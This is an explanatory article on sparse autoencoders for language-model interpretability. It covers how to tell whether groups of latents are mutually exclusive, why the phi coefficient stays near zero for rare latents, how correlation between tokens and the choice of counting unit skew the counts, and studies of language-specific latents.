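# Mutually exclusive and anti-correlated groups of sparse autoencoder latents

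## Sparse autoencoders and when a latent fires

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent's value is zero on most inputs, and the latent fires when its value is above zero. Researchers read the text on which a latent fires and give the latent a label, such as "French text". These labels form a partial list of what the language model represents.

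Some latents almost never fire together, such as one for French and one for German, since a passage is normally in one language or the other. Such groups interest researchers because they could reflect a categorical variable inside the model, meaning one that takes exactly one of several values at a time. They could also be a by-product of how the autoencoder learned its dictionary. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of how sparse autoencoders work.

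### From text to directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small public model used in many experiments, this vector has 512 numbers. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows a typical procedure of cutting a large text collection into sequences of 128 tokens, running them through Pythia-70M, and recording the vector at every token after one chosen layer. The autoencoder then receives these vectors one at a time, without the text they came from. The vector at a comma can still encode which language the sentence is in, because attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens, has already added information from earlier tokens.

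An activation vector is also an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, and a common hypothesis holds that the model represents each property of the text as a direction in that space. The further the arrow extends along the "French" direction, the more strongly the model represents French. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the hypothesis as an equation:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

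Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero or more. A feature here means a property that the network represents. The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more properties than that. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It is possible because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, but it causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others look slightly present too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this trade-off in tiny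 networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far these results carry over to real language models.

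Superposition would explain why single neurons are poor units of study. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If features are directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

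### Encoder, decoder and loss

The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector x into one score per latent and then sets many of the scores to zero:

p = Ex + b

z = ReLU(p)

E is a matrix with one row for each latent, and b now stands for a learned offset for each latent. ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The results, z, are the values of the latents. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from them:

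x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is now the learned decoder direction of one latent, and c is another learned offset. The number of latents, m, is the dictionary's width. It is usually far larger than the dimension of x, as superposition requires.

Because z is never negative, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. If the network represents two things as opposite directions along a single line in activation space, the autoencoder needs two latents to cover them.

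Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, give in its standard form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, here the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' values. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy training trades for a smaller penalty. Without the penalty, a wide dictionary could rebuild x from many latents at once, and no single latent would need to mean anything.

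This loss has a loophole. Halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to hold every decoder direction at length one.

### Which latents fire

Under ReLU, a latent fires whenever its score is positive, however slightly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that a latent's score tends to be high when the matching feature is present and low when it is absent. But a low score is not always negative, so the latent also fires weakly when the feature is absent. Lowering the offset b removes these weak activations, but it also shrinks the genuine ones. The L1 penalty also shrinks genuine activations, because it penalizes the size of each value as well as its presence.

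JumpReLU instead gives every latent its own threshold. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero. The penalty is λ times the number of latents that fire, rather than the sum of their values. This number changes only in jumps, so it has no slope for ordinary training to follow. Training therefore uses the scores very close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss would change if the threshold moved.

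TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the k largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, with no sparsity penalty in the loss. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this rule by choosing the largest scores across a batch of tokens during training, so more latents fire on some tokens than on others. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold.

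Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent fires on a given vector depends only on its own score, but under TopK it also depends on the scores of the other latents. This matters for studying which latents fire together, because once k latents are firing, another can fire only if one of them stops. Bolik and colleagues note that a TopK autoencoder therefore cannot simply add latents as a text gains properties.

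The cutoff also makes firing sensitive to small changes. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, took five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, each pair covering one layer of a model and the next, and set a single latent at the first layer to zero. In 74% to 89% of cases, this altered which latents fired at the second layer, and the latents that came on or went off accounted for most of the total change in value. In a ReLU pair, latents crossed zero in 69% of cases, but they accounted for only about 5% of the change, since a ReLU latent that has just come on has a value near zero. Two latents can therefore look exclusive, or fail to, because of small differences in scores near the cutoff.

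L0 measures sparsity as the average number of latents that fire per token. Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the usual range. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's public set of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, targets values from 10 to 150, with widths from about 16,000 to about a million. Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Dividing L0 by the width gives the average firing rate, the share of tokens on which the average latent fires. The public autoencoders for Pythia-70M that Li used fire 16 latents out of 32,768, so the average latent fires on one token in 2,048.

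Some latents, called dead latents, never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents could die during training without preventive measures, and that 7% were still dead in their largest dictionary. A dead latent never fires together with any other latent, but this gives a researcher no information about the model.

### A worked example

Take a network whose activation vectors have only two numbers, and a dictionary of three latents with these decoder directions, each of length one:

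d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

Let the rows of E equal the decoder directions, let all the offsets be zero, and let λ be 0.5. The activation vector is x = (3, 0.5). Each score is the product of x with one direction, added up over the two coordinates, which gives 3 for the first latent, 0.5 for the second and −2.2 for the third. The third is negative because d₃ points away from x. What happens next depends on the rule:

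| Rule | Latent values | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Latents firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L1 penalty | 3, 0.5, 0 | (3, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds at 1 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 0.25 | none | 1 |

The losses can't be compared across rows, because the penalties measure different things, but within a row they show what training would do. The ReLU autoencoder reconstructs x perfectly at a loss of 1.75, but latent values of 2.75 and 0.25 would lower the loss to 1.625 and make the reconstruction too small in both coordinates. This is the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. For JumpReLU, letting the second latent fire would remove the error of 0.25 but add 0.5 to the penalty, so the loss on this input is lower when that latent doesn't fire.

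The second latent does not fire in two of the three rows, although x has a small positive component along its direction. When a latent does not fire, its score has not exceeded the threshold, but the activation vector may still contain some of the property.

The example also shows how to compare two latents by their decoder directions. Their cosine similarity is the product of the two vectors divided by both lengths:

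cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is 0 for the first and second latents, −0.6 for the first and third, and −0.8 for the second and third. With three vectors in only two dimensions, some cosines have to be large in size. Between random directions in 512 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.04 in size, and a value of 0.4 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

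Cosine similarity is useful for matching latents across dictionaries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, treated a latent in a wide dictionary as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in a narrower one was below a threshold, which was 0.7 for autoencoders on GPT-2. But cosine similarity compares only weights, so two latents with perpendicular decoder directions may fire together constantly or never. The only way to find out is to count how often they fire together on real text.

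### Latents and features

Training an autoencoder produces latents, while features belong to the network and would exist even if nobody had trained an autoencoder on it. McDougall and colleagues use the word "latent" to keep the two apart. Much of the literature, including work by Li and by Bricken and colleagues, calls the autoencoder's units features. *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, uses "feature" for the unit and "concept" for the property of the input.

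The distinction between latents and features matters because the loss does not require them to match. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not recovery of the network's own structure. Leask and colleagues give an example in which a network has six features, three for colours and three for shapes. A narrow dictionary might have one latent for each feature, so that a blue square fires two latents. A wider dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that a blue square fires only one. The wider dictionary is sparser, but none of its latents is a feature of the network.

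It is also unclear how real the features themselves are. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description, though they thought it telling that similar features appeared in different models. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, while admitting that this is slightly circular. Here we need only the weaker assumption that the network represents some properties and not others, and that a latent may or may not correspond to one of them.

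Exclusion between latents is hard to interpret because of this gap between latent and feature. In the narrow dictionary of colours and shapes, the latents for red, green and blue never fire together because each shape has one colour. This exclusion comes from the data, and the network has a matching variable. In the wider dictionary, all nine latents exclude one another, and a researcher who took them for nine values of a single variable would miss that colour and shape are separate. In the extreme case, the autoencoder can produce exclusion by itself. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an autoencoder with unlimited width could reconstruct every vector perfectly using only one latent per token. Every pair of latents would then be exclusive, whatever the network was doing.

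Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives in front of nouns such as "shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the noun's latents to keep firing and new ones to join them. On synthetic data with known features, wide enough autoencoders behaved this way. On language models, some of the noun's latents stopped firing, and the changes in the set of active latents did not match human judgement of how much the concept had changed. The noun was still in the text, so its absence cannot explain why those latents stopped. The network may represent a described object differently from a bare one, or the autoencoder may represent the noun with other latents, as happens when a broad latent splits into narrower ones or a specific latent absorbs the role of a general one.

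The same uncertainty applies to any two latents that never fire together. The properties they respond to may not occur together in the text, the network may represent those properties as alternatives, or the autoencoder may have split them between latents in a way that corresponds to nothing in the network.

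## When two latents count as mutually exclusive

Exclusion between two latents is a matter of counting. A researcher runs the language model and the autoencoder over N tokens of text and sorts the tokens into four cells, according to which of the two latents fire. Here is an invented example with a million tokens:

| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fires** | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
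| **A does not fire** | 10,000 | 970,000 | 980,000 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Latent A fires on 2% of tokens (p₁) and latent B on 1% (p₂). They never fire on the same token, so their joint rate p₁₂ is zero. If they fired independently, the joint rate would be p₁p₂, or 0.02%, which is 200 tokens in a million.

Two latents are anti-correlated when their joint rate is below p₁p₂. In this example, any overlap under 200 tokens would meet the definition, although an overlap of 190 could easily come from chance. Strict exclusion means zero overlap, and near-exclusion means an overlap that is above zero but a small fraction of what chance would produce. There is no natural cutoff for "small", but 1% of the expected overlap (2 tokens here) is reasonable. Strict exclusion and near-exclusion both count as "mutually exclusive" if the sample is large enough that we would expect some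 overlap by chance.

There are good reasons not to require that two latents never fire together. A single token with a score near the cutoff can break strict exclusion, and some text falls between two alternatives. In a study of which latents fire together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found one latent for "some of" and another for "all of", and both fired on "many of".

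The counts also depend on how high an activation must be to count as firing. Clarke and colleagues ignored activations below 1.5 in GPT-2 Small to reduce noise, and Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ignored activations of 1 or less. A higher cutoff removes weak overlaps, but it also lowers both latents' firing rates and therefore the overlap expected by chance. Any comparison with chance has to use firing rates measured with the same cutoff.

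### How much overlap to expect by chance

Most latents fire so rarely that two of them would seldom meet even if they were unrelated. If A and B fire independently, each token has a probability p₁p₂ of having both, so the expected overlap in N tokens is

expected overlap = N p₁ p₂

Studies of word pairs use the same quantity. For example, *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) multiplies the counts of two words and divides by the size of the corpus.

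The probability of no overlap is (1 − p₁p₂)^N, which is very close to e^(−N p₁p₂) when both latents are rare. This falls below 5% once the expected overlap, N p₁p₂, exceeds ln 20, or about 3. For two latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, p₁p₂ is one in a million, so zero overlap becomes surprising only after about 3 million tokens.

Many samples are much smaller than that. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) ran 78,749 tokens through GPT-2 Small to compare the words around each latent's activations, and kept latents that fired on at least 0.1% of tokens. The sample wasn't built for studying exclusion. If two latents at the 0.1% floor fired independently, they would overlap on 0.08 tokens on average, and 92% of such pairs would show no overlap.

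Testing every pair in a dictionary takes even more tokens. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs. If all its latents fired independently on 0.1% of tokens, about 27 million pairs would still have zero overlap after 3 million tokens. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The probability of zero overlap must then be below about 1 in 10 billion, which requires an expected overlap of about 23, or about 23 million tokens. A researcher who picks one pair in advance, for instance because its labels name two different languages, does not need this correction.

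Clarke and colleagues compared observed overlaps with p₁p₂ in a sample of 2.048 million tokens. Many pairs overlapped much less often than independence predicts, and some overlapped more often. In their widest GPT-2 Small dictionary, about 30 of the 49,152 latents fired per token, an average firing rate of 0.06%. Two latents that fire at that rate have an expected overlap of 0.76 tokens, so 47% of such pairs would have none by chance. Because overlaps are whole numbers, every such pair must fall above or below its expected value. Latents in the narrower dictionaries fire on a larger share of tokens, so a shortfall there is better evidence of mutual exclusion.

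Ruling out independence also takes less data than establishing near-exclusion. If a sample of N tokens contains no overlap, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true joint rate is about 3/N. In the invented example, this limit is 3 tokens in a million and chance predicts 200, so the latents overlap at most 1.5% as often as chance predicts. For two latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, a sample of 3 million tokens gives a limit of one in a million, which equals the chance rate. Showing that this pair overlaps less than 1% as often as chance predicts would take about 300 million tokens.

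### Why the phi coefficient stays near zero

Researchers often reduce the four cells to a single number, the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In terms of the rates, it is

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Phi is 0 for independent latents and 1 for latents that always fire together. It would be natural to expect −1 for latents that never do, but setting p₁₂ to zero gives

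φ = −p₁p₂ / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)) = −√( p₁p₂ / ((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)) )

When two mutually exclusive latents have the same firing rate p, their phi coefficient is −p/(1 − p). *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) also gives this result for rates up to one half. Two exclusive latents that each fire on 20% of tokens have a phi of −0.25, and two that each fire on 0.1% have a phi of about −0.001. Phi reaches −1 only when one latent fires on exactly the tokens where the other does not.

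The formula holds only when zero overlap is possible, which requires the two firing rates to sum to at most 1. Two latents that each fire on 60% of tokens must overlap on at least 20% of them. The appendix of a finance paper, *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), gives the general bounds, which cover this case.

The table below lists the bound and the sample sizes from the same arithmetic. The last row uses the lowest firing rates in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a synthetic test set of 16,384 known features with firing probabilities from 0.05% to 40%.

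| Firing rate of each latent | Expected overlap per million tokens | Tokens before zero is surprising at 5% | Tokens after correction for 537 million pairs | Lowest possible phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 75 | 570 | −0.25 |
| 1% | 100 | 30,000 | 230,000 | −0.01 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 million | 23 million | −0.001 |
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 12 million | 92 million | −0.0005 |

A search for pairs with phi below −0.1 would therefore miss nearly all exclusive pairs, because it would miss every pair whose latents both fire on less than 9% of tokens. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes from these bounds that phi is not a particularly useful measure for events.

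The bound also qualifies a claim in *MetaSAEs* (2026), which trains autoencoders with a penalty meant to make their latents harder to decompose and uses phi to check the result. The paper argues that changes in firing rates alone cannot move phi, because the formula already divides by a term that depends on them. This is true for independent latents, whose phi is zero at any firing rate, but the phi of mutually exclusive latents moves from −0.25 to −0.001 as their firing rates fall from 20% to 0.1%. The comparison in *MetaSAEs* is partly protected from this problem because both of its autoencoders fire 64 latents per token on average and have similar distributions of firing rates.

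Dividing phi by its lowest possible value fixes the scale. The square roots cancel and leave

φ / φₘᵢₙ = 1 − p₁₂ / (p₁p₂)

So the corrected phi depends only on the ratio of the joint rate to the chance rate. Reporting that ratio directly is simpler, along with the expected overlap, which shows how much data supports it.

Other common measures handle exclusion no better. Li and colleagues compared phi with several alternatives for grouping latents that fire together. Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens on which both latents fire by the number on which at least one does. It is zero for every pair that never fires together, whether chance predicted 40,000 overlaps or 0.01. The simple matching coefficient is the share of cases on which the two latents agree, including those where neither fires. Counted over tokens, it would be 0.998 for two exclusive latents that each fire on 0.1%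 of tokens, close to the 1 it gives identical latents.

Pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p₁₂/(p₁p₂), goes to minus infinity when the overlap p₁₂ is zero. Salle and Villavicencio (2019), in *Why So Down?*, note that finite text collections produce many such pairs because their statistics are unreliable. People who work with word statistics often replace all negative values with zero, which is harmless for finding words that go together but removes the scores that identify exclusive pairs.

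### Neighbouring tokens are not independent draws

The arithmetic so far is for N independent tokens, but tokens from the same document are correlated. Once the first token of a single-language document shows that it is in Portuguese, later tokens add almost no information about its language. A million tokens from 1,000 single-language documents therefore give only about 1,000 independent samples of language.

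Treating tokens from the same document as independent can make unrelated latents look mutually exclusive. Suppose that latent A fires on every token of Portuguese text and latent B on every token of legal text, and that each kind of text independently makes up 2% of documents. In a million tokens from 1,000 documents, the formula N p₁p₂ gives an expected overlap of 400 tokens, so zero overlap would look practically impossible. But the expected number of Portuguese legal documents is only 0.4, and the probability of having none is 67%. Their absence would become surprising at the 5% level only after about 7,500 documents, rather than the 7,500 tokens that the formula implies.

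Some latents respond to single words and fire in scattered places, so their number of effective draws is closer to the number of tokens. Most latents lie between these extremes. Shuffling documents avoids having to guess the number of effective draws. The researcher keeps each latent's firings within a document unchanged, pairs A's firings in one document with B's firings in another, and counts the overlap. Repeating this many times shows how often zero overlap would occur if the two latents were unrelated. For the Portuguese and legal latents, it would occur in about two-thirds of shuffles.

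How the text is sampled also matters. Li and colleagues took at most one passage of 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents, so no long document could dominate the counts. The same number of tokens from a few hundred books would contain far fewer independent samples of any property that stays constant through a book.

### Tokens, sentences and documents

So far, two latents overlap only if they fire on the same token, but many studies use larger units. Li and colleagues counted two latents as occurring together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens, because they wanted to find latents that belong to the same kind of document. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, studied a biology textbook. They marked a latent as present in a sentence if its highest value there passed a threshold set for that latent,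 and as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any of the sentences.

Under such rules, enlarging the unit can create overlap but never remove it, because two latents that fire in the same sentence also fire in the same chapter. For example, a latent for nouns might fire on 20% of tokens and a latent for verbs on 15%, with no token on which both fire. If each token were an independent draw, both latents would still fire in about 95% of 20-token sentences. A latent for French and one for German would usually be exclusive by sentence as well as by token, and would overlap at the document level only in bilingual texts.

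Two latents may never fire on the same token because they fire in sequence, not because they represent alternatives. For example, one may fire on the first piece of a long word and the other on the second. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which counts latents by document, found that some pairs occur in the same documents mostly because they fire on the same token or on consecutive tokens. Document counts cannot distinguish these two cases, although the latents overlap in the first and may be mutually exclusive by token in the second.

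The right unit for counting overlap between latents depends on the property under study. Part of speech varies from word to word, so overlap has to be counted by token. A whole passage is usually in one language, so for language latents, exclusion by sentence or document is a fair and stricter test. Larger units give fewer samples, and the expected overlap has to be calculated from the share of sentences or documents in which each latent appears, which is usually much larger than its share of tokens.

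Even when co-occurrence is counted per token, some tokens distort the counts. Clarke and colleagues found strong co-occurrence in Gemma-2-2b on the beginning-of-sequence token, so they left it and similar special tokens out of their counts. If two latents that are otherwise mutually exclusive both fire on this token, they overlap once per sequence. With 128-token sequences, that is 0.8% of all tokens, which is enough to hide the mutual exclusion of any rare pair.

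### From pairs to groups

A categorical variable such as language has many values, so a researcher looking for one needs groups of latents. A group is exclusive if at most one of its latents fires on any token, so there may be tokens where none fire. It is complete if exactly one fires on every token to which the group applies, so it would always supply a value, as a categorical variable does.

The average number of latents firing is the sum of their firing rates, and it does not settle the matter. Five latents at 20% have rates that add up to 1 whether or not they have anything to do with each other. The full distribution separates the cases:

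| Latents firing on a token | Five independent latents at 20% | Complete exclusive group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 6% | 0% |

For independent latents, the share with exactly one firing is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. In a complete group it is 100%.

Rare latents satisfy "at most one" much more easily than "exactly one". If five independent latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens, 99.999% of tokens have at most one of them firing, because usually none fires, but only 0.5% have exactly one. A lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence that a group is exclusive unless we would expect many overlaps by chance, but a group is unlikely to look complete by chance.

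*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives each value of a categorical variable its own probability and adds a separate probability, q₀, that no value is present. In a complete group one value is always present, so q₀ = 0. The size of q₀ affects which arrangements of the dictionary's directions are stable. With five equally likely values, every arrangement is stable once q₀ reaches 37.5%, and this threshold rises towards one half as the number of values grows.

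A group of latents is complete or incomplete only relative to the tokens it applies to, which may be called its domain. A group for grammatical tense applies to verbs, so it is not incomplete just because none of its latents fire on a comma. Researchers should define the domain independently of the latents, for example by using labels from a grammar tool or the known language of each document. If they define it as the tokens on which some latent in the group fires, every exclusive group is complete by definition. With an independent definition, they can describe the group by the share of the domain on which at least one latent fires and the share on which two or more do.

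The domain also changes the expected overlap, sometimes enough to reverse the conclusion. Suppose a domain contains 10,000 tokens out of a million, and two latents each fire on 2,000 of them and nowhere else. Over the whole sample, each latent fires on 0.2% of tokens, so the overlap expected by chance is 4 tokens. Within the domain, each fires on 20% of tokens, so the expected overlap is 400. If the actual overlap is 40 tokens, the latents fire together ten times as often as expected over the whole sample, but only a tenth as often as expected within the domain.

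Latents for alternative values of one variable can appear positively correlated when counted over all text. Clarke and colleagues built clusters from latents that often fire together, and one cluster covers the months of the year, although a word normally names only one month. One possible reason is that these latents share a domain and are all silent on the great majority of tokens. A researcher who discarded every positively correlated pair before looking for exclusive groups could lose the groups most likely to matter.

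### Why a search of the whole dictionary returns mostly meaningless groups

Searching for every set of latents that never overlap, without first choosing a domain, produces an enormous number of sets by chance alone. In such a search, two latents are connected if their overlap is zero, and a set qualifies if all its latents are connected to one another. A dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 3 × 10²⁰ sets of five. If each latent fired independently on one token in 2,048, the average rate in the public Pythia-70M autoencoders, more than 10¹⁸ of these sets would have no overlap in a sample of 2 million tokens.

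More data removes accidental sets but not trivial ones. Li and colleagues observe that many latents in the early layers of Gemma-2-2b correspond to a single token. Two latents that respond only to different tokens cannot overlap in any amount of text. A dictionary with 1,000 such latents contains about eight trillion exclusive sets of five, and almost all of them are arbitrary, such as latents for "Tuesday", a semicolon, "kidney", "although" and "Oslo". These latents do exclude each other, because each position in the text holds only one token, but the five tokens are not values of any common variable except token identity.

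Rare topics produce the same result less obviously. A latent for knitting patterns and a latent for tax law may never fire on the same token, because hardly any text is about both. Dead latents are worse, since they never fire and so fit into any mutually exclusive set. A minimum firing rate removes dead latents, and a minimum expected overlap removes pairs that would rarely fire together even if they were independent, but neither removes single-word latents that fire often enough.

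A search that requires completeness on a domain chosen in advance is much less likely to return spurious groups. The five words above would fail because they cover almost none of the nouns, verbs or any other natural class of tokens. A set of tense latents that covers 95% of verbs, with two firing together on only 1% of them, would be hard to assemble by chance, even from a dictionary with millions of latents.

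## Exclusive latents for languages, scripts, parts of speech and text genres

Researchers have found latents that match particular languages, writing systems, parts of speech and kinds of text, all of which look like categorical variables. Exclusion is a property of a pair of latents, but most of the studies measured the selectivity of single latents, which is how much more often or more strongly a latent fires on text with one label than on text with other labels.

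If one latent fired only on French tokens and another only on German tokens, the two would never fire on the same token. In practice, a latent that researchers select for one label also fires on some text with other labels, so two such latents may overlap a great deal. How much we can infer about exclusion therefore depends on how much firing on other labels the selection rule allows.

### Languages

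Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much more strongly they fire in one language than in others. They took the same sentences in ten languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese) and ran them through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then applied public sparse autoencoders to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. The score of a latent for a language L is

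ν = μ − γ

Here μ is the latent's mean value over the tokens of L, and γ is the average of its mean values in the nine other languages. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the four top-ranked latents for each language scored much higher than a randomly picked latent, which scored close to zero. For most languages, the top latent also scored far higher than the rest.

A latent with a high ν for one language can also be strongly active in a closely related one, because ν subtracts an average over the other nine languages. Suppose a latent has a mean value of 40 on French text, 36 on Spanish text and 0 on the other eight languages. Its ν is 36 for French (40 − 36/9) and about 32 for Spanish (36 − 40/9), so it would rank high for both. Something like this happened in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents in layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15.

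Deng and colleagues then tested whether the model relies on these latents' directions. For each language, they removed the directions of its top two latents from the activation vector:

x′ = x − d̂(d̂ · x)

Here d̂ is a latent's decoder direction scaled to length one. The operation removes the part of x along that direction, whether or not the latent fires. Prediction error rose much more on text in the target language than on text in the other languages, although the size of the effect varied a lot between layers. In some layers, removing two French directions together raised the error on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum, and for Japanese the joint effect was nearly zero.

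These ablations are good evidence that the directions matter to the model's handling of French, but not evidence of exclusion, because a French latent could fire weakly on Spanish text without its direction mattering much there. They also suggest that French is spread over more than one latent, which makes it harder to find a group with one latent per language.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) counted how often latents fire instead of averaging their values. Their main model was Llama 3.2 1B, with a TopK autoencoder (k = 32, 131,072 latents) on the output of the feed-forward network in each of its 16 layers. The text covered 15 languages, with roughly 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each.

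Their method, SAE-LAPE, starts from pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which a latent fires. Dividing each pₖ by the sum over all languages gives proportions qₖ that add up to 1, and the entropy of these proportions measures how evenly the latent's firing is spread:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₁₅ ln q₁₅)

The entropy is 0 for a latent that fires in only one language and ln 15, about 2.7, for one that fires equally often in all 15. A latent is selected if it fires on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language, and its firing rate in every other language is below half of its highest rate. Of about two million latents in the 16 layers, 540 met these criteria, mostly in the middle and late layers.

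The 50% threshold allows a lot of overlap. A French latent that fires on 80% of French tokens and 39% of Spanish ones would count as specific to one language, as would a Spanish latent with the same rates reversed. On Spanish text, the two must fire together on at least 19% of tokens, since 80% and 39% add up to 119%. If they fire independently within each language, they overlap on 31% of tokens in a sample that is half French and half Spanish, compared with the 35% expected by chance, so they would be anti-correlated but far from exclusive.

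Under the 98% threshold, two latents for French each fire in at least 98% of French sentences, so both fire in at least 96% of them. Andrylie and colleagues also found that latents for the same language often fire on the same tokens, and that the values of some are moderately to highly correlated. The 540 latents therefore cannot form one exclusive group. A candidate group would have to take one latent from each language or treat all the latents for a language as a unit.

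Such a group would be close to complete on sentences in the 15 languages, because the selection rule requires each latent to fire in nearly every sentence of its language. English may be an exception. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English latents are narrower and often less frequent, because English dominates the training data of both the model and the autoencoders. Deng and colleagues left English out of most of their analysis because models tend to treat it differently. Without a broad English latent, a language group would often have no active member on English text, even if its members never fired together.

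Andrylie and colleagues also used the latents to identify the language of new text. They counted how often each language's latents fired across all tokens and layers, then chose the language with the highest count. On a standard language-identification test, this method did slightly worse with Llama 3.2 1B than fastText, a conventional text classifier. With two Gemma 2 models, it was broadly comparable to fastText overall but weaker on certain languages. The method can be accurate even when the latents for different languages overlap a lot, because the correct language's latents only have to fire more often than the others.

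Some of the latents also fire on languages other than the one in their label. A "Turkish" latent in layer 10 fires on verb endings common in Romance languages, and a "Japanese" latent in layer 8 fires strongly on pieces of Bulgarian words. Both passed because they fire much less often in those languages than in their own.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, worked with a different kind of vector. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the output of multilingual-e5-large, a model that converts a whole text into one vector for use in search. The vector is an average over the text's tokens, so a latent either fires for a text or does not. For each latent i and language ℓ they calculated p(i, ℓ), the share of texts in ℓ for which i fires, and sorted latents with a threshold τ of 0.999:

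- **Frequent in ℓ:** p(i, ℓ) is at least τ.
- **Language-unique for ℓ:** the latent is frequent in ℓ, and its p is below τ in every other language.
- **Overlapping:** the latent is frequent in two or more languages.

The word "unique" is misleading at this threshold, because a latent that fires for 99.95% of French texts and 99.8% of Spanish texts would count as unique to French. "Overlapping" refers to one latent shared by several languages, not to two latents that fire together.

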